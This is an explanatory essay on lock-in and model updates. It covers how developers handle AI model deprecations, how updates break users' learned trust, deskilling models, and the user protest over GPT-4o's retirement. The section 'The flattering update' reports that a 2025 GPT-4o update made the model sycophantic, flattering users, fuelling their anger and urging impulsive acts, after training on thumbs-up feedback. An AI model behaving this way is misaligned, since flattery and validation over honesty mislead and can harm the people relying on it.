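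Other makers did the same. Sites began to favor Gecko, the engine that drew pages in Mozilla's later browsers, so the developers of the Linux browser Konqueror added the words "like Gecko" to their string, in an episode that *History of the Browser User-Agent String* quotes. Google's Chrome inherited the whole pile. The sample strings in Chromium's *User-Agent Reduction* contain the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit, KHTML, Gecko and Safari as well as Chrome. (Chromium is the open-source project on which Chrome is based.)

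New dependencies kept appearing. When Apple's Mac operating system went from version 10 to version 11 in 2020, games built with older versions of Unity, a popular set of tools for making games, could not read the new number and failed to load. *capping macos user agent* (2021) describes a first repair, in which Firefox reported version 10.16 to one games site, but this didn't fix the problem on other sites. Firefox and Safari then stopped reporting any version above 10.15.7, and Chromium's *Intent to Ship* proposed that Chrome do the same. A site that reads the user agent string today can't tell a new Mac from one several years old.

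Any browser maker could drop the old names in its next update, but the first to do so would get broken pages, much like a firm that adopts a new file format before its partner does. Internet Explorer's first version shows that this danger was real at the time, and Chromium's developer notes still warn that servers may reject requests if the format changes. There is therefore a strong case for calling the string lock-in, and it is somewhat more burdensome than the false leap day.

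The user-agent string also helped advertisers track people, because it revealed details of each user's computer. Google removed some of those details without changing the names in the string. Google's *Prepare for Chrome's user‑agent reduction* explains that Chrome 101 replaced the minor version numbers with zeros, and Chrome 107 replaced the details of desktop operating systems with fixed values. Sites can now request most of the removed information through a separate interface, and old sites still get a string in the format they expect.

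### Warnings that programmers ignore

Developers usually announce a feature's removal in advance. Deprecation is the announcement that a model or interface will be withdrawn, and shutdown is the date it stops working. In an ordinary code library, programmers who use a deprecated feature see a warning, but the feature keeps working for at least one more release.

Many programmers do nothing when software they have built on is deprecated. Kim (2026) reviews the research in *When the Model Retires*. Romain Robbes and colleagues followed deprecations through a collection of Smalltalk programs and found that many of the affected programs were never changed in response. Anand Sawant and colleagues found that Java programmers largely ignored the warnings and never updated most of their code that used deprecated features. Studies of Python libraries, Android and the JavaScript package collection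 npm found similar patterns.

Ignoring the warning is often reasonable, because a program can keep using its old copy of a library for years. Customers don't have that option when the software runs on someone else's servers, as web services and most commercial AI models do. On the shutdown date, every request fails. A service can also cause problems while it is still running. Kim cites work by Dhanushka Jayasuriya and colleagues showing that changes in a service's behavior affect the programs that call it, even when the interface stays the same.

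### When an AI model stops answering

Kim's study is the first to measure across many applications how programmers respond when a provider retires an AI model. Kim searched GitHub for commits, which are changes to a program saved with a short message. The search covered messages from 2024 to September 2026 that combined the name of a retired model or endpoint (an address to which programs send requests) with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". It found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories, or code collections. After Kim filtered out automated updates and commits that moved toward the retired model, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of these, 3,933 involved models that had shut down by the time of the study, and 72 percent of those 3,933 commits came after the shutdown date.

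But the filters let through many commits that weren't migrations, such as edits that tidied a list of available models. Two coders read a sample of 300 commits, half from before shutdown and half from after, and agreed that only 62 percent were genuine migrations. That share was lower before shutdown, so the raw figure of 72 percent of migrations coming after shutdown was too low. Kim corrected it by weighting each group of commits by its share of genuine migrations. Suppose, to use round numbers, that 45 percent of the commits before shutdown and 80 percent of those after were genuine. Out of 100 commits, the 28 from before would count as 12.6 migrations and the 72 from after as 57.6, so 82 percent of genuine migrations would come after shutdown. Kim's estimate, which uses separate rates for each provider, is also 82 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 79 to 84.

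Kim's abstract goes too far in equating "after shutdown" with "after the application had started failing". The coders classed 40 percent of the genuine late migrations as repairs to something in production, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a fault and 14 percent as cleanup. Some of the programs were probably not in use, and others may have dropped the model earlier and removed its name later. Clear repairs after shutdown make up about a third of all genuine migrations. That is still a lot of broken software, and the repairs were slow. Only 27 percent of the late commits came within a month of the shutdown and 55 percent within three months.

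Some failures were hard to notice. In 8 percent of genuine migrations, the program had returned an apology, an empty result or a stock answer instead of reporting the error. For example, one application for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Commit records are also incomplete, because Kim could see only public code, and only changes whose messages named the retired model. Programmers who never migrated left no commit to count, and GitHub's search returned a limited number of results for busy months. The late share was between 80 and 82 percent at every level of popularity, from hobbyists' experiments to well-known projects. Among 85 repositories that went through more than one retirement, 73 percent of migrations were late the first time and 73 percent were late on later occasions, though the later fixes came sooner after the shutdown.

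### How much does notice help?

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring its public models. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models but sometimes only two weeks for previews. Kim estimates that 89 percent of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, with notice periods of 60 to 114 days, compared with 13 percent of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, a set of tools for building chatbots that was shut down after a year's notice. The table shows raw shares for individual retirements, which differ slightly from the corrected estimates.

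| Retired model or interface | Notice in days | Commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

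In Kim's regression, each doubling of the notice period cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60 percent.

Much of this depends on the Assistants API. Kim lists six Anthropic retirements, whose raw late share averages 89 percent, and five OpenAI retirements with 179 to 234 days' notice, whose share averages 77 percent. The difference is modest given that the OpenAI customers had two or three times as much warning. The Assistants API is also unusual because customers had to rewrite code rather than change a model name, which may have made them plan ahead.

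Its low figure is also partly due to timing, because OpenAI shut the interface down on August 26, 2026, and Kim's data end about a month later. So far, 13 of every 100 migrations have been late. If only 27 percent of late migrations arrive in the first month, as elsewhere, those 13 would eventually become about 48, and the late share would rise to about 36 percent. That is still far below 89 percent, so long notice probably helps, but less than it appears from the raw figures.

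Programmers seem to hurry less when a shutdown date moves. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and programmers kept migrating away from it at a steady 23 to 29 commits a week, with no rush before either date or after the shutdown. But after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, the weekly number of fixes jumped to 25 times its earlier level. Kim can't tell whether there was no rush at Google because it switched the model off gradually or because fewer people in the sample depended on it.

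### Changing the name and changing the behavior

Most migrations look trivial. The median one changed two files and added 14 lines, and 93 percent replaced the model's name in place. A migration's size depended on how much the programmers had built around the model.

| Type of application | Commits | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
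| Agents that use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from documents | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on the customer's own examples. The result works only with the original model, so the customer loses the investment when that model is retired. The figure of 693 lines is based on 62 commits. Among the migrations the coders confirmed as genuine, the medians for the three larger types ranged from 224 to 411 lines.

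Lines of code measure what programmers did, which may be less than what the change required. Only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mention a set of tests for comparing the new model with the old, and 11 percent of the changes add a line that checks or evaluates anything. The other programmers presumably changed the model's name without testing the new model, so users would be the first to notice if it behaved differently.

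*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Tursio, a company that sells software for searching business databases, describes the work that a careful migration takes. In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4-32k, the model Tursio had built on. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI then deprecated with three months' notice, and settled on GPT-4.1. The paper reports that Tursio's old prompts passed 100 percent of the company's tests with GPT-4-32k, 98 percent with GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent with GPT-4.5-preview. Tursio had tuned those prompts until GPT-4-32k passed, so the perfect score doesn't show that the oldest model was the best.

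The new models failed to do things the old model had done without being asked. A question about a trend "over time" implies date order, but GPT-4.1 often didn't sort the results. It also treated a column called TIMES_LATE, evidently a count of late events, as a measure of time. GPT-4.5-preview added remarks that Tursio's software could not interpret. OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows instructions more closely than earlier models and infers unstated rules less readily.

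Tursio makes an average of 33 model calls per question, so if the 2 percent failure rate applied to each call independently, about half of all questions would involve at least one error. The tests may well have covered whole questions, in which case far fewer would be affected. Tursio replaced a prompt of a few sentences with a page of rules and examples, got every test to pass on GPT-4.1, and built a further set of 110 questions for the next model change. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how many hours this took, so it can't be compared with the time spent changing the model's name, which took a few lines of code.

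In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. They collected 20 requirements, such as giving a warning about the weather, for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travelers and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and the selection varied, so the researchers could compare how well a model met each requirement when it was stated and when it was not. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time, which gives a developer little reason to write it down.

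They then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3. In most cases an update left a behavior unchanged or improved it, but in 22.9 percent the behavior got worse. Losses of more than 20 percent were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for answers that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to write them than the May version. Hyrum's Law applies here as it did to the hash table, because developers had relied on something that the model happened to do and that OpenAI had never promised.

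All six models date from 2024, and newer ones follow instructions better. This may not close the gap, because a model that follows instructions more strictly could also infer less of what they leave out, as GPT-4.1 did for Tursio. Developers could not simply write everything down either, because accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19 percent as the prompts got longer, particularly with the smaller model. Yang and colleagues improved results and shortened the prompts with a method that selects which requirements to state and leaves the rest to the model's defaults. But this also fits each prompt to one model's defaults, which could make the next update more disruptive.

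### Forced retirement and the provider's hold

Kim's evidence suggests that customers' adaptations to a model rarely keep it from being retired. Providers switched models off on schedule even though most customers in the sample had not yet moved, and the repairs customers needed were usually small. Each customer can change models independently, whereas the dates affected by Microsoft's false leap day are in worksheets that Microsoft doesn't control and that have to agree with one another.

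Kim's sample is biased toward this conclusion because it includes only models that providers retired or scheduled for retirement. If a company had quietly kept a model running because too many customers relied on it, that model would not appear in the data. People who talk to a model directly can also resist its retirement much harder than programmers do, as ChatGPT's users later did. And retiring a model doesn't always remove its quirks, since the goblins in ChatGPT's answers outlasted several versions.

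The records are more informative about dependence on a vendor. Of 2,236 migrations whose messages named the new model, only 8 percent switched providers, while another 16 percent added a second provider. Most customers moved to the successor that their provider recommended. Just 3 percent of the migrations were in programs that already had a layer for switching between providers, and 70 percent of those were late too. Customers may stay because switching costs are high, because the successor is good, or because changing one name to a similar one is the quickest repair. The commits don't show which reason applies, but for an application that only sends prompts, habit and convenience seem more likely than high switching costs.

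Customers changed provider in 7 percent of cases, whether or not the commit described something breaking. Kim argues from this that providers could give longer notice without losing many customers. The same figures also suggest that providers lose few customers by giving short notice, and so have little commercial reason to lengthen it.

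## Can a more accurate update leave people working worse?

Few of the programmers in Kim's study seem to have tested a new model before switching to it. But people who take a model's advice every day test it as they use it, and some learn quite precisely which answers to distrust. Because they have adapted to that model's errors, an update that changes where the errors occur can make what they learned useless or even harmful.

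### Knowing when to overrule

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. The doctor uses the predictions to decide who joins a costly support program. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

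Here is a made-up example of how this can hurt. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old model's 50 errors are all on younger patients, so the doctor accepts its advice on the elderly and decides the other cases alone, getting 97.5 percent of them right. The new model makes only 20 errors, all on elderly patients.

| | Old model | New model, doctor unaware | New model, doctor has relearned |
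|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 950 right | 980 right | 980 right |
| Elderly patients | 200 (accepts advice) | 180 (accepts advice) | 195 (decides alone) |
| Younger patients | 780 (decides alone) | 780 (decides alone) | 800 (accepts advice) |
| Doctor and model together | 980 right | 960 right | 995 right |

The model's accuracy rises by three percentage points, but the team's falls by two. The doctor accepts all of the model's new errors and misses all of the improvement, because it occurs in cases where the doctor had stopped following the model's advice. Once the doctor relearns when to trust the model, the update is well worth having.

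How long that takes depends on what the doctor can see. The new model is wrong about one elderly patient in ten, so after seven such patients there is a roughly even chance that it has made at least one error. But a readmission may take weeks to happen, and if the support program works, a patient the model rightly flagged will stay out of hospital and look like a false alarm.

### An experiment with a robot called Marvin

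Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a web game in which nobody could have expertise. Paid online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. The right answers looked random to the workers, so the only thing they could learn was when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing.

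Each worker saw 150 objects. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. One group got a compatible update, after which Marvin erred only on a subset of the objects it had gotten wrong before, such as small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, which introduced some new errors. Workers with the compatible update earned more than workers whose Marvin never changed, while those with the incompatible update earned less, even though both updates were equally accurate.

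The payoffs made this result likely. A worker who knew exactly when to trust Marvin would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the update could add at most 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single new error cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose the penalty to imitate high-stakes work, which is reasonable, but with a smaller penalty or a longer game, the incompatible update could have raised earnings. Earnings also stabilized again after the disruption. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the general pattern as a drop followed by an eventual return to the earlier level, with a slower return when users can't see how the model's reasoning has changed.

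Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), a follow-up user study, examined how people learn when the AI is wrong. Twenty-five workers played each version of the same game. They scored better when a single pattern described Marvin's errors than when there were two, and scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. One worker played a version in which Marvin was wrong about small circles. The worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then on small blue ones, then slipped up on a red one again before treating all small circles alike. This took about 45 objects, many of which cost the worker money. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, so the averages may overstate how well people learn.

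An update could therefore do harm even without adding errors in total, if it replaced a simple pattern of errors with a complicated one.

### Penalizing new errors

The full version of the paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), introduced compatibility as something a developer can measure and train for. The compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors.

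In the doctor's case, the new model keeps 930 of the old model's 950 right answers, a score of 97.9 percent. The team still does worse, because all 20 lost answers are in cases where the doctor relies on the model. Bansal and colleagues also define a "local" score, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the model. By that measure, the new model scores 90 percent on the 200 elderly patients. A developer with thousands of users can't track when each of them trusts the model, so the overall score is usually the only one available.

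To test ordinary training, they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three kinds of prediction. The second model was always better overall. The table gives the compatibility scores, averaged over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 72% | 53% |
| Whether a borrower will default | 66% | 63% |
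| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 40% | 76% |

Few developers would deploy a model trained on 200 examples, so these scores are probably lower than a typical update would get. Some loss seems unavoidable, though. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, trained a simple credit model twice on identical data, changing only the random seed, and the second model kept 94.5 percent of the first one's right answers. (Their figure for how many errors the two models shared implies something nearer 91 percent.)

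The remedy is a change to the loss used in training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss, counted only where the old model was right)

With λ at 1, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts double. Suppose the developer can choose between the update above, which makes 20 errors, all new, and a cautious one, which makes 30 errors that the old model also made. If we count errors instead of using the usual logarithmic loss, the first update's loss is 20 + 20λ and the second's is 30. The cautious update therefore has the lower loss when λ is above one half, so training would favor it.

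Bansal and colleagues varied λ and found that developers could usually gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but each further gain meant losing much more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, which worked less well, partly because the new model copied the old one's mistakes. Later methods may have reduced this tradeoff. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports fewer new errors on two standard image datasets, with equal or better overall accuracy.

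### What language models have added

The 2019 experiments used a toy robot and small classifiers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counted new errors in five real updates of open language models, such as the one from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. In one example, the older model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, which the test counts as correct, and the newer one named the howler monkey.

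| Test | Right answers lost | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 25–29% | −0.6 to +14.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3–24% | +3.1 to +35.6 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 5–55% | +1.8 to +32.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10–25% | +1.2 to +18.3 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 10–14% | +2.2 to +15.0 |

These are large losses for updates that nearly always raised the average. But the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase. The older versions got between 28 and 42 percent of the multiple-choice test right, so some of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses. Updates did much less damage where the older model was already good. Qwen2.5 solved nearly all of the school mathematics problems, and Qwen3 failed 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had solved. Updates to today's leading models may well lose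 few right answers on tasks the models already do well and many more on tasks near the limit of their ability, where users most need to know when to overrule them.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested people, which Sheng and Lu did not, but it didn't test an update. Participants answered 30 hard questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the always-right model 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the always-right one.

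Trust also began high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. Five conversations are few, and someone who worked for a month with an adviser that was always wrong would probably notice. Still, if people can't tell that adviser from one that is always right, they are unlikely to notice an update that changes one answer in twenty. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a study by Pareek and colleagues in which telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures.

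People do seem willing to change their habits when they know the model is different. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 2023 and 2024. Users settled on their own ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions and then mostly kept to them. But when 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing began to vary again, about as much as a beginner's. This shows that habits can loosen among people who choose to switch models, but not that they then find better ones, because the study measured wording rather than the quality of the results.

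### When treatment hides the risk

In the game, a worker's decision never changed whether an object was defective. In a hospital, acting on a prediction is supposed to change the outcome, which spoils the data the hospital would use to judge or retrain the model.

Suppose a model correctly flags 100 patients as having a 40 percent risk of sudden deterioration. Staff treat all of them and prevent half of the cases, so 20 patients deteriorate. In the records, the model now appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two and raised 80 false alarms instead of 60. A model retrained on those records forecasts a 20 percent risk for such patients. If the hospital treats only patients above 30 percent, it stops treating them, 40 of the next 100 deteriorate, and the next retraining raises the forecast to 40 percent again. The forecast keeps alternating, as in the earlier example of a forecast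 that flips between 0 and 1, and these patients go untreated every other round.

The opposite can happen with diagnoses. If doctors enter the model's diagnosis in the record when they are unsure, its false alarms are recorded as confirmed cases, and the next model trained on those records learns to repeat them. This is a better candidate for lock-in because the data then support the error.

Adam and colleagues (2020) warned in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that feedback between a model and its future data could degrade the model over successive updates. Vaid and colleagues (2023) ran a larger simulation in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, starting from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Retraining a model that predicted deaths just once reduced its specificity (the share of survivors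 it correctly left unflagged) by 9 to 39 percent. They also found that one model can spoil the data for another, since specificity fell by 8 to 15 percent when they built the death model after the hospital had begun acting on a model for kidney injury.

Vaid and colleagues used real admissions, but they had to assume how often staff would follow the advice and how well treatment would work. The size of the loss depends on both, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The researchers found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may need to record when staff use a model. A hospital that did so from the start could separate the effect of treatment from the patient's original risk. If it waited ten years to begin, it could not recover the missing information, so correcting the model gets harder with time even if nobody has formed a habit.

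### Two models of losing skill

A doctor who waits for the alarm may also get worse at spotting patients who need attention without its help. Two papers from 2026 model how that loss of skill could become permanent. Their results show what would follow from certain assumptions, since neither paper fits its equations to data on real people.

In Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, a person has a skill level *s* and delegates a share *p* of the work to an AI system with skill *a*, all between 0 and 1. Skill and delegation change together:

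rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

rate of change of *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, people gain skill from work they do alone and lose it when they delegate, with a strength set by Δ. In the second, they delegate more whenever the AI system's expected error is smaller than their own, that is, when *a* is above *s*. The constant κ sets how quickly they adjust.

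This produces two stable states. In one the person has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other the person has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a tipping point, where the person's skill equals the AI system's. With the paper's default Δ of 2 and an AI system of skill 0.5, the tipping point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of 33 percent. A person with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 20 percent ends up fully skilled. If the AI system's skill is 0.7 instead, the tipping point moves to a skill of 0.7 and a share of 18 percent, and the same person eventually loses the skill altogether.

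At the start, the person's skill grows at the same rate in both cases, so early progress gives no warning. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that a better AI system enlarges the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill state. This result depends on people adjusting how much they delegate. A person who always delegated 20 percent would settle at a skill of 0.67 from any starting point, however good the AI system was.

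The claim that people end up worse off also assumes that someone who keeps practicing eventually becomes perfect and so outperforms any AI system. If the system does the work better than a practiced person ever could, losing the skill matters little until the system fails, changes or disappears. If it disappears, *p* is zero, and in Huang and Vishnoi's equations skill then climbs to 1 from any level above zero.

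*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about withdrawal. It models adaptive capacity, the ability of a worker or organization to diagnose unfamiliar problems and try alternatives. Exploration builds this capacity and routine work erodes it. The key assumption is that capacity rebuilds faster when there is more left to build on, such as mentors and working routines. In the model, if AI assistance replaces enough exploration for long enough, capacity falls below a threshold, and ordinary exploration can't restore it even after the AI system is gone. Economists and physicists call this hysteresis.

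With Battu's illustrative numbers, the trap is quite hard to fall into. Without AI, capacity settles at about 95 percent of its maximum, and the threshold is about 5 percent, so an organization would have to lose nearly all its capacity before withdrawing the AI failed to help. But this assumes that exploration immediately returns to its old level of 0.85. If people had lost the habit and exploration returned only to 0.6, the threshold would be 21 percent. Battu also notes that recovery would be smooth if rebuilding depended less strongly on existing capacity, and that an AI system that prompts more exploration would raise capacity instead.

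*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the decision to check an AI system's work as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by not checking but everyone is worse off when nobody checks. A hospital could therefore lose the ability to catch a model's errors even if each doctor delegated sensibly.

### What measurements of skill show

The most direct clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced an AI system for spotting growths called adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. But the study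 did not assign patients at random, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) found something similar in mathematics, in a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students who practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent worse on an exam they took alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and did no measurable harm on the exam. The students who used the ordinary chatbot had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one, and the result fits Battu's point that the design of the system matters as much as the amount of use.

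Huang and Vishnoi cite further studies of writing, programming and mathematics that also found better assisted work and weaker unassisted work, with large differences between users. So the first half of both models has some support, but there is much less for the second half, that people get stuck. A test of hysteresis would have to take the AI system away for good and check whether the skill came back over the following months, and neither the Polish nor the Turkish study did this.

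### Keeping users' knowledge or fixing the model

Penalizing new errors protects what users have learned about where a model fails, but it can also keep old errors in place. The developer may pass over a more accurate model because its few errors are where users don't expect them, so the old errors remain even though the penalty doesn't reward them.

In the doctor's example, the cautious update makes 30 familiar errors on younger patients, so the doctor works as before and the team still gets 980 cases in every thousand right. With the more accurate update, the team gets 960 right until the doctor relearns, and 995 after that. If relearning takes 500 patients, the team loses 10 cases in that time and makes up for them over about the next 670. A developer that always chose the cautious update would never disturb the doctor, but would permanently give up 15 correct decisions in every thousand.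 This would be close to lock-in as defined at the start if the developer knew about the loss and kept to the cautious update only because doctors had learned the old errors, provided that switching would have been less disruptive when fewer doctors had anything to unlearn.

The developer can reduce the conflict by announcing the update and showing which kinds of cases have changed, although Bansal and colleagues point out that updates may come too often to retrain users each time, and that there may be no summary people can understand. The developer can also send risky cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with a tenth of all requests in three updates, and total accuracy clearly improved in only one, because the old model also got some cases wrong that the new one would have got right.

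The choice between a more accurate update and a more compatible one depends mostly on feedback. A doctor who quickly finds out which predictions were wrong will soon relearn when to trust the model, so the more accurate update is probably better. A doctor who rarely finds out would take very long to relearn, which seems to favor the compatible update. But as Jones and colleagues' experiments showed, people without feedback may never have learned when to distrust the old model, and then the compatible update keeps the old model's errors without protecting anything its users had learned.

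## Why did users oppose the retirement of GPT-4o?

While workers in the Marvin experiments learned when an adviser was right, many users of GPT-4o, long the default model in ChatGPT, got used to how it talked to them. They protested when OpenAI first removed it in August 2025, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company removed it from ChatGPT again six months later.

### The flattering update

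OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced the model on May 13, 2024, as able to work with text, sound and images together. It remained ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI kept changing it during that time, and users could not always tell how. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for an August 2024 update say that the company would have liked to explain how the answers differed, but was still working out how to measure and describe such changes.

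The update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the probable cause. In one stage of training, reward signals score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

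Some expert testers had said the new version felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the withdrawn version's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Neither account mentions anyone who asked for that version back.

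### Removed, restored and retired

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the new model as sparing with emojis and less effusively agreeable. On prompts written to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent, apparently GPT-4o's rate, to less than 6 percent.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, the programmer Willison (2025) found that this was the biggest complaint on the ChatGPT forum he was reading. The next day, OpenAI said in an announcement Willison also posted that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that it would watch usage before deciding for how long. It soon put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, Sam Altman,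 OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 friendlier. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's promise of small touches such as "Good question" and its statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The developer who posted it was about to release a product built on GPT-5 and was annoyed to find "Great question!" in answers that hadn't contained it before.

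OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29, 2026, that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. Their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

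The 0.1 percent figure makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and 0.1 percent of them is 500,000 people, although fewer will have used the model on any one day. The percentage also seems to include free users, who had lost the model in August. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could still choose it.

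Business customers could use GPT-4o inside their customized chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could still reach it through the API after that. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026, when OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest API version. One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it instead. GPT-4o will leave the API too on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

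### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first wave of protest using all 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two people coded each post. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13 percent expressed practical dependence on it, and 6.3 percent expressed both. Most posts fit none of the study's ten codes.

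The 13 percent figure for practical dependence probably overstates how much of the protest was about work. That category includes a code for feeling valued, validated and understood, which the coders gave to 143 posts. They gave the code for productivity and automated tasks to only 55 posts, or 3.7 percent. Some of those 55 did describe real losses. One was from a person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow.

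Wu's far larger study covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February. About 22,900 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to how OpenAI had treated it. Each post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
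| Conversational style and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

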